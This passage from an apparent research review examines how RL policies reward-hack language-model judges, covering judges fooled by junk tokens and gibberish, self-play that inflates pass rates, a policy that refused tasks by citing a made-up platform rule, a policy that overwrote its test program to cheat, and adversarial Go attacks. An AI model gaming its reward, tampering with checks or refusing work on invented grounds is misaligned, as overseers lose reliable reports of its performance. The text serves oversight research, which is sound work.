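In a more recent experiment, the judge also made a large difference and the policy's size almost none. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met since the last checkpoint, weighted by importance, was rejected by all three of a group of frontier models. With GPT-4o-mini as judge on the medical questions, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge and the 7-billion policy, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The frontier models' verdicts are not gold labels,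 and they may share some of the judge's mistakes.

The results for creative writing were less clear. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories that a judge preferred. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others gave one immediately. Against a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the largest policy reached the highest peak, but it did so around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. We would expect this pattern if the capability gap decides how badly a judge is fooled. But against a judge of the same size that gave its verdict immediately, larger policies ended up with better stories.

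The reasoning judge was the more accurate of the two on a fixed test set, so neither the size difference nor ordinary accuracy explains why the largest policy declined early against it. The measure of story quality was itself a language model that was trained on Reddit votes and answered without reasoning, so it may favour stories that similar judges score highly. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

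### Twelve policy–judge pairs

In October 2026 Wang published an experiment designed to separate the two accounts. The policies were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The experiment paired them with eight frozen judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, using twelve of the possible pairs. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward, between 0 and 1, reflected how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

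Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before training, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the policy had used up. If FPR₀ is the false-positive rate at the start, the *fooled fraction* is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

For the 7-billion-parameter judge whose false-positive rate rose from 22% to 54%, h is 0.32/0.78, or about 0.41. The *onset* of fooling, which measures how fast the policy learns to fool the judge, is the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays at least that high for two successive five-step windows. Wang later added a version with a threshold of 0.3. The *plateau*, which measures how badly the judge is fooled later in training, is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

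Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality on each policy's own answers using *AUC* (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairings are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Unlike a false-positive rate, AUC does not depend on where the developer sets the threshold for accepting an answer.

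| Judge | AUC on 0.5B policy | Plateau | AUC on 1.5B policy | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.975 | 0.677 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 0.374 | 0.873 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.697 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 0.673 | – | – |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 0.989 | – | – |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 0.853 | – | – |
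| Qwen3, 0.6B | – | – | 0.702 | 0.980 |

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, but size was a poor guide across families. With the 0.5-billion policy, the judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus from 0.37 to 0.85. Switching from the 7-billion OLMo-2 judge to the Qwen judge of the same size would lower the plateau by 0.48, while switching from the 1-billion to the 7-billion OLMo-2 judge would lower it by only 0.14. The 7-billion Qwen judge did best even though both policies were also Qwen models. That counts a little against the conjecture from OpenAI's experiment that a verifier is easier to fool when it resembles the prover.

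Across the twelve pairs, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that separated right from wrong better at the start tended to have lower plateaus. AUC still leaves a lot unexplained. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge both had an AUC of 0.84 with the smaller policy, but their plateaus were 0.82 and 0.67.

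Two comparisons, which Wang chose before running the pairs with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, tested the gap account directly. The gap was the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. In one comparison, the gap was 2.40 in the judge's favour for the 0.5-billion policy and the 3-billion Qwen judge, and 1.49 for the 1.5-billion policy and the 7-billion Qwen judge. The 3-billion judge also had the larger lead in size, with 6.3 times its policy's parameters against 4.9 times for the 7-billion judge. On the gap account, the 3-billion judge should have resisted at least as long, but its policy reached onset in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other policy. The plateaus were 0.82 for the pair with the 3-billion judge and 0.41 for the pair with the 7-billion judge.

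The factor of 3.5 is somewhat fragile, because the 7-billion-parameter judge's plateau is just below the threshold of 0.5, and one of the four runs against that judge never reached the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the factor is 2.6. In the other planned comparison, the pair with the larger gap also reached onset sooner, at about 19 steps rather than 37.

At the plateau, even the best judge accepted about half of the policies' wrong answers, and all the others accepted at least three quarters. No policy's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than 4 percentage points during training. When Wang rewarded the policies for matching the gold labels instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 points, so training against a judge had probably kept it from a real gain. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance.

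### Why the two accounts are still hard to separate

The planned comparisons are evidence against explaining the results by the capability gap alone, but they vary the policy as well as the judge. In both, the pair with the larger gap had the smaller policy. A policy that starts with 33% accuracy writes many more wrong answers than one that starts with 61%, which might by itself make the onset earlier. Comparisons with the same judge gave mixed results. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, the larger policy took almost twice as long as the smaller one to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the two policies took about equally long to reach 0.3, but the larger one reached 0.5 first.

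The statistics have a similar weakness, because for a given policy the gap is the judge's AUC in log-odds minus a constant, so the gap and AUC rank that policy's judges in the same order. Only comparisons between the two policies can separate the effect of the gap from that of AUC. The plateau's correlation with the gap was −0.30, weaker than its correlation with AUC, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations just touches zero. The same is true for onset. These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the twelve pairs as independent when many share a judge or a policy.

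AUC depends on the policy as well as the judge. Each of the four judges that faced both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. A much stronger policy might therefore lower a judge's AUC enough to make the judge easy to fool. The judge account would then support the same warning about strong provers as the gap account.

The experiment also gives little evidence about the case that matters most for oversight, where the judge is weaker than the policy. The judge was at least as large as the policy in eleven of the twelve pairs. In the other pair, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a 0.6-billion Qwen3 judge about as fast and as completely as it fooled the 1.5-billion Qwen2.5 judge. But the smaller judge solved problems about as well as the policy, came from a newer family and used a different prompt format. The comparison judge was already accepting 98% of wrong answers,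 which left hardly any room for a smaller judge to do worse. Wang had stated in advance that this pair could not decide between the accounts. The original candidate was a 0.5-billion Qwen2.5 judge, but its AUC of 0.58 was below Wang's minimum of 0.60, so the experiment lacked the kind of very weak judge that would have been the hardest test of the gap account.

Most pairs had only two to four training runs, and all used the same task and prompt. Wang is the sole author, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. Wang locked a written plan for each stage before running it, disclosed the deviations and checked the figures, which makes it easier to spot choices made afterward to suit the results. But some of the most useful analyses, including the correlations and the log-odds measure of the gap,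 were added after the results were in. An independent replication with larger policies and genuinely weaker judges would be more informative than further analysis of these runs.

### A model that learns to fool itself

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou who led *Variation in Verification*) used self-play to test what happens when the policy and the judge are the same model. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each GSM8K question and judged them without a reference answer. It then trained on pairs of its own answers, learning to prefer the one it had accepted over the one it had rejected. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its hidden reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

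After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the full test set had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy had stayed near 20%. The rise came at least partly from changes in the answers. When Zhou froze the original judge and tested it on a smaller set of 128 problems, its false-positive rate rose from 65% on the original model's wrong answers to 89% on the trained model's. The same rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion model and from 61% to 89% for the 14-billion one, while their accuracy changed little (from 32% to 33% and from 42% to 39%).

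These figures are hard to explain by the judge's quality alone. A 14-billion-parameter judge should be better than a 4-billion one, yet both ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers. Each judge faced a policy of its own size, so if the capability gap decides how badly a judge is fooled, the outcomes should be roughly the same, as they were. The 8-billion judge was the strictest at the start and accepted the most wrong answers at the end. However, the final rates were all close to the maximum, which could easily have hidden real differences between the judges.

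To test whether the judge's verdicts caused the rise, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the known answer exactly. The gap between pass rate and accuracy no longer widened, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was both policy and judge, the pass rate was inflated in only three of five runs, so self-play does not always find a judge's weaknesses, even with the same model and method.

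The difference between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers can raise the pass rate above accuracy. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason freely, it solved 84% of a related set of problems. After self-play, its pass rate exceeded its accuracy by only 8.6 percentage points, even though it accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

### What a larger judge would catch

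If the policy had learned to exploit weaknesses found only in one small judge, a developer could solve the problem by having a bigger judge check the answers. Zhou tried this with judges that were not used in training. The table gives each judge's false-positive rate on the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before and after self-play. The last column applies Wang's formula for the fooled fraction to the two rates, to account for how lenient each judge was at the start.

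| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (the original judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |

Replacing the 4-billion-parameter judge with the 14-billion one would raise the share of wrong answers rejected from 9% to 23%, so most would still pass. The Gemma judge has three times as many parameters as the original judge but would do slightly worse. The Llama judge did best, despite being smaller than the Gemma and 14-billion Qwen judges, and self-play hardly affected it compared with the others.

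A larger judge can also mislead a developer who uses it to check on training. From the rates Zhou reports, the 14-billion-parameter judge would have passed about 65% of all the model's answers before self-play and about 80% afterwards, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. A developer without gold labels could reasonably take the rise as independent confirmation that the model was improving. The same caution applies to experiments that use a large model as the standard of truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not carry over to human labels if reward models tend to make the same mistakes.

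In Wang's data, a new judge seems to share more errors with the old one when the old one was better. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion Qwen judge hardly fooled a 3-billion Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. For answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion Qwen judges, the fraction ranged from 0.07 to 0.36. Perhaps a poor judge accepts mistakes that most others would notice, while only better-hidden mistakes get past a good one. But the kinds of mistakes were similar under weak and strong judges, and the figures for the 7-billion judge include some correct answers that were misread. If the pattern is real, replacing a poor judge will catch a large share of the errors it missed, and each later upgrade will catch a smaller share of what the previous judge missed.

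The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues collected are consistent with this. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, wrongly ticked about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For instance, each often ticked a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

After self-play, a panel that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all accept an answer still passed most wrong answers, with a rate of 55% in one run and an average of 65% over three. If the judges had erred independently in that one run, the panel would have passed 47%. The overlap between their errors therefore made the panel worse, but the bigger problem was that each judge accepted most of the wrong answers by itself.

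Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse. During training, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was not part of the reward, also accepted 85% of wrong answers instead of 56%. Rewarding a policy for convincing several judges at once favors errors that they all miss, and an outside judge may miss those errors too.

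### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring the answer left its false-positive rate at 72%. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer first and could accept only a match, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. When this second method supplied the reward for self-play, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy did not become more accurate.

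The 4-billion-parameter judge solved 93% of these problems on its own, so it had most of the knowledge it needed to reject the wrong answers, but seeing a plausible answer misled it. Part of the improvement may have come from a higher token limit. Ordinary verdicts were limited to 256 tokens, while in the Gemma runs the judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens when solving problems on its own.

Writing its own solution first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem. Zhou also had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each of 120 coding tasks, and measured how far their approval of the chosen program exceeded its success rate in tests. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first reduced this excess from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the excess from 59 to 64 points.

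If the judge works out its answer independently, the method guarantees a limit on how often it is fooled. The judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate is at most its own error rate on those problems. That limit is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of them and 80% for one that solves 20%, although the actual rate could be much lower because two wrong answers seldom match by chance. But the judge also accepts a correct answer only when it finds that answer itself, so it would reject a much stronger prover's correct answers to the problems that only the prover can solve.

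## Which of a verifier's errors does a prover find, and can tests predict them?

A prover can fool a verifier that is much more capable than itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters until its answers fooled two far stronger judges, neither of which had supplied its rewards. Success in such cases depends on whether the prover comes across an error that the verifier makes. The verifier's accuracy is a poor predictor of which errors a prover will find.

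### A weak policy and two strong judges

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters, as the standard of quality. It scored answers to ordinary requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned much smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these examples. Some small judges learned to score immediately, while others also learned from the large judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then froze the small judges and trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against them for up to 1,200 steps.

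Every policy trained with a judge that scored without reasoning first eventually earned high rewards from that judge while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, generally delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, seemed to prevent it. As the policies trained with them earned higher rewards, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

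The researchers read the answers and found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4-billion judge had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a 350-word essay about personal habits, it refused, cited a made-up platform rule against writing essays, marked the response as finished and added a note approving of the refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. When they used gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it still missed the trick after they rewrote its instructions to target it.

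The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing two answers instead of scoring one. On creative writing, the policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 and a little less than OpenAI's o3, both much stronger models. On a set of harder requests, it won 39%. A second Llama policy, trained with a small judge that compared pairs of answers, won 86% on those requests, about the same as o3.

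Practice against a judge of 4 billion parameters taught a policy to fool gpt-oss-120b, a judge of 120 billion. To find out why, Liu and colleagues trained new reasoning judges that learned only from the large judge's scores and never imitated its reasoning. The new 4-billion judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the old one had (85.1 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained against the new judges no longer earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Imitation had probably copied some of the large judge's blind spots into the small one, so a policy that learned to exploit them in the small judge could also fool the large one. This doesn't explain why the policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which the small judge had never imitated, although OpenAI made both large judges.

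Keeping a prover away from the real judge therefore gives little protection if the prover can practise on an imitation. Checking the prover's progress with a larger judge failed here, as it had in Zhou's self-play experiment, because gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising while the answers became useless. The result depends on the policy as well as the judge, since policies that started from two Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard.

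### Go programs that lost to weak players

Earlier experiments with Go showed the same thing with an even greater gap in ordinary skill. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that was trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and won more than 97% of games, though it played so badly that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that was about to be captured, which KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned to use the same attack without a computer, and it worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

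KataGo is a Go program that chooses moves rather than accepting or rejecting answers, so it is a verifier only by analogy. But the adversary searched for positions that KataGo misjudged, much as a policy searches for answers that a frozen judge misjudges. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against them. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. After the developer added positions from that attack as well, another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. Both adversaries used variants of the ring.

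Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, much like the prover-verifier games in which OpenAI retrained its verifiers. The final defender beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. An adversary trained against that final version, with about a quarter of the defender's training compute, won 42% of games at 65,536 search steps. Another, which had never played the intermediate defenders, used less than 5% of the defender's training compute. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps, but only 4% at 4,096.

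Using a different type of neural network in the program didn't help either. A version built on a transformer, the architecture behind language models, lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it. Human players find the different rings similar and about equally easy to defend against. The programs seem to have learned to handle the particular rings they had seen without learning what makes a ring dangerous. Tseng and colleagues think that a larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, but in their experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them.

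This experience calls for caution in interpreting tests of frozen verifiers, such as the one Anil and colleagues introduced. When an attack that used to work fails, the defender has learned about that attack, but only a newly trained attacker can show whether the underlying weakness is gone.

### Accurate judges that accept empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much cruder kind of error, which they came across when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to submit short phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them, even though it had the correct answers for comparison.

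They then gave a range of judges ten trivial responses to questions from five collections. The responses consisted of punctuation or an opening phrase and contained no answer, so every acceptance was an error.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% |
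| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted five times as many of these responses as the 7-billion one, even though it agreed better with human graders on ordinary answers. Within the Qwen family, the acceptance rate was lowest for the smallest model, which was also useless as a judge. As size increased, the rate rose, fell for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and rose again for the largest two.

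A judge's prompt can matter as much as its size. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried 13 kinds of junk answer on the same judge and fooled it only 1.2% of the time on average. Their usual prompt for such judges left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense, which may explain much of the difference. The false-positive rate depends on the whole setup, including the prompt and the program that extracts the answer, so a developer who changes any part should measure it again.

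Huang and colleagues also found that making a judge more accurate can make it easier to exploit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, using a program to compare its answers with the correct ones and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as a judge to reconsider any answer the program rejected. They then fine-tuned the judge on labelled verdicts. In a test on answers the program had rejected, the fine-tuned judge recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%.

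The more accurate judge failed in training. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward jumped, while its score from GPT-4o, the trusted standard, diverged from the reward and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Training with the original judge showed no such divergence and produced a better policy.

This was puzzling, because the original judge also accepted symbols and gibberish in more than a fifth of direct tests. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was not strong enough to exploit those errors. They got better results with xVerify, a judge from another project, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. It rejected nearly all the junk answers, and in training the gap between its rewards and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.004. But skipping the reasoning does not always protect a judge, since Liu and colleagues'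 policies exploited every judge that scored immediately. Those judges had to assess open-ended writing with nothing to compare it to, while Huang and colleagues' judges were given a correct answer.

### How often the prover meets the error

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple explanation of why a policy exploits one error and not another. Training can reinforce a kind of wrong answer only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Suppose that the policy writes N answers at each training step, that a share p of them follow a certain pattern, and that the judge accepts a share f of answers with that pattern. The expected number of rewarded examples per step is

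exposure = N × p × f.

Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. They studied 14 patterns of junk answer, mostly taken from Huang and colleagues. They measured f for each judge by submitting a fixed example of each pattern on 471 problems, and p for each starting policy by sampling 4,000 answers from each of two problem pools. They recorded all the scores before training began.

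The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers followed any of the 14 patterns. At that rate, a policy writing 256 answers per step would earn one reward from them every 36 steps, even if the judge accepted them all. So before each run, the researchers planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by junk, giving each pattern a share of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the shares between runs so that a pattern common in one starting policy was rare in another, while the judges stayed the same.

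The main experiment had 36 runs with seven frozen judges, including three control runs with no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of these runs, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the policy's most common pattern in only 2.

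Acceptance rates alone still helped predict which patterns would be exploited. Lyu and colleagues calculated the chance that each measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, this was 97% for exposure, 94% for the acceptance rate alone, and 38%, worse than guessing, for the judge's overall accuracy. Exposure helped most in predicting which of several widely accepted patterns would come first.

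In each of six further runs, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure's prediction differed from that of at least one other measure, the acceptance rate or the rate of production. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps each time. These runs are stronger evidence than the first 12 because the competing predictions differed by design.

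The results also help explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both DeepSeek judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, where planting had made the right pattern common enough. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the crucial patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The policies were equally capable in that comparison, so the original judge had been protected by how rarely they produced junk that it rewarded.

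In their own tests, Huang and colleagues had measured a much smaller difference between the two judges on symbols, partly because they averaged over several examples of each pattern. An average can hide a single string that a judge often accepts, and a policy needs only one such string. For some judges, Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate of one particular string differed from the average for its pattern by as much as 67 percentage points. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge released in 2026 rejected almost everything they tried but accepted one symbol on 85% of problems.

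### Why hard problems are dangerous

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, although the judges accepted junk equally often on hard and easy ones. The original policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times.

The training method explains much of this. It takes eight answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of

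√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

An accepted answer has a weight of about 2.5 when it is the only one of eight accepted, and about 0.5 when six are accepted. On a hard problem, an accepted junk answer may be the only rewarded answer in its group, in which case training pushes the policy strongly towards it. On an easy problem, several correct answers are rewarded too, so the junk answer has less weight. Across the experiment, an accepted junk answer carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

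This matters for oversight because developers use stronger judges and longer training mainly for tasks the policy cannot yet do. A judge might look safe throughout training on easy tasks, then fail soon after the developer switches to harder ones. However, the two groups of problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### Fixing one error at a time

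Even if exposure identifies the most dangerous pattern, blocking that pattern may not prevent exploitation. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern. The policy exploited the same pattern as before when they blocked the one the judge accepted most often. When they instead blocked the pattern the policy had been exploiting, it started exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern the policy exploited in three of the four runs.

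It does not predict what happens after that. In several runs a second pattern later overtook the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. Some of these later patterns had started with exposure so low that they seemed unlikely to matter. Once most of the policy's answers follow a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, a pattern that it accepts 90% of the time gets more reward than average, so training makes it more common as long as the policy still produces it occasionally.

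The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary training. It used one small policy, and in the main runs about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were planted junk. A pattern had typically been rewarded several hundred times before it counted as exploited. At the policy's natural rate, that would take thousands of steps unless the rate rose during training. All the patterns were known in advance and easy for a program to detect. It would be much harder to list every way a solution can be plausible but wrong, such as leaving out the last addition in a sum, and to measure how often a policy makes each mistake.

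### The same judge with a different prover

The formula for exposure shows why test results with one prover may poorly predict results with another. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step and the judge has two blind spots, A and B.

| Prover | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| First | B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Second | B | 3% | 90% | 6.9 |

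A developer who audits the judge with the first prover would expect trouble from A and might decide to deal with B later. But with the same judge, the second prover earns 6.9 rewards per step from B, more than twice what the first earned from A. The formula Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs predicts that exploitation would start at about step 90 for the first prover and step 40 for the second.

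An audit with today's prover may not hold for a stronger one. A stronger policy might well produce less junk and would find more of the problems easy, which should make it safer. But it may also write kinds of wrong answers that the weaker policy never produced, and the developer cannot sample them before the model exists. The developer also cannot predict from a model's size how often it will produce such answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two Qwen models began to hack, while a Llama model of similar size hardly did.

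The acceptance rate can also change. Lyu and colleagues could treat it as fixed because they tested fixed strings. Zhou and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for mistakes inside a real solution tends to rise with the prover's ability, so both factors in the formula may increase together.

Exposure is the better guide when the developer knows which policy it is about to train. When a future prover's behavior is unknown, it is safer to treat any pattern with a high acceptance rate as a problem, even if the current policy almost never produces it.

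### What a useful test reports

A verifier's error rate doesn't measure whether a prover can cause the errors. The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes two experiments that show why this matters. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the questions, and the trained policy still solved 72% of test problems, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. In the other, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and the policy's accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%. A policy can learn to write a word, but nothing it writes makes a random mistake more likely. The experiments used different tasks, so only the direction of the difference between their results is informative, not its size.

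A test meant to predict what a stronger prover might do should first state its attack budget. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows how easily this can be done for simple verifiers. Ray built checkers with deliberate bugs and searched a fixed pool of wrong answers for ones they accepted, using only the checkers' verdicts. In 100 trials with a mathematics checker, the search found an exploit within two queries 94 times and within four queries every time. It found none in stricter versions of the checkers. These were toy programs, and the fixed pool limited what the search could find, so the figures do not apply to language-model judges. But reporting success by number of queries shows developers how the risk changes with effort, which a single pass rate does not.

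The budget must be large enough for late failures to appear. The policies of Liu and colleagues showed little sign of their eventual strategy before step 700. The budget must also cover several runs. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge against which five of ten training runs collapsed, though the runs differed only in their random seed. A developer who ran only one would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

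Testers should also report the prover's size and measured skill, and repeat the attack with provers of several strengths. The existing evidence covers a narrow range of provers. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

The prover's access to the verifier matters as much. The prover may see only a verdict, or it may see a score or the verifier's weights, or have an imitation of the verifier to practise on. Giving an attacker more access doesn't always make a test harder for the verifier to pass. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model that resisted an attack that used the model's internal values, but a policy exploited the same model in ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer should therefore test the kind of access the prover will have, as well as any stronger kinds.

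A prover can also have access to the software around the judge. In another experiment from the survey, a policy could overwrite the program that tested its code. Its first attempts failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded, and it eventually cheated in 99.9% of cases. Agents that can run commands may attack the scoring system in this way, and a test that only submits answers to a judge cannot detect it.

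A test must include some kinds of attack that the verifier's developer did not train against. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned judges on 20,000 truncated solutions labelled as wrong, which brought the false-positive rates on their ten trivial responses close to zero, even for responses unlike the training examples. However, they did not train a policy against the improved judges. Another team in the survey did so after fine-tuning a judge on strings that had fooled it. The average number of wrong answers accepted during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. Yet a new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, just as new attacks still worked on Go programs that had been defended against a known one.

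Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted score beside the reward. Measuring the errors of several provers' answers at several points in training would give a curve for each prover. These invented figures show the false-positive rate of one frozen judge.

| Prover's parameters | No search | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
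|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 billion | 6% | 9% | 18% | 45% |
| 100 billion | 8% | 14% | not tested | not tested |

The smallest prover's rate levels off near 10%, but the second row shows that a larger prover keeps finding errors. A developer who tested only the smallest prover might wrongly conclude that there were none left to find. A short test would also miss the difference, because the two provers are only 3 percentage points apart after 100 steps. The developer most needs the two missing figures, which the rest of the table can suggest but not establish. Even a curve that has long been flat may turn upward once the policy finds a new strategy, as the scores did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

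## How fast does oversight fail as the gap widens?

A developer who cannot test a future prover could measure how today's models fare against one another and extend the trend. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with four games in which one language model oversees another. It estimated that if the overseen model were 400 points stronger than its overseer on a common rating scale, oversight would succeed between 9% and 14% of the time in three of the games and about half the time in the fourth. These figures are extrapolations, because no two of the models tested were 400 points apart.

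### Rating the overseer and the overseen

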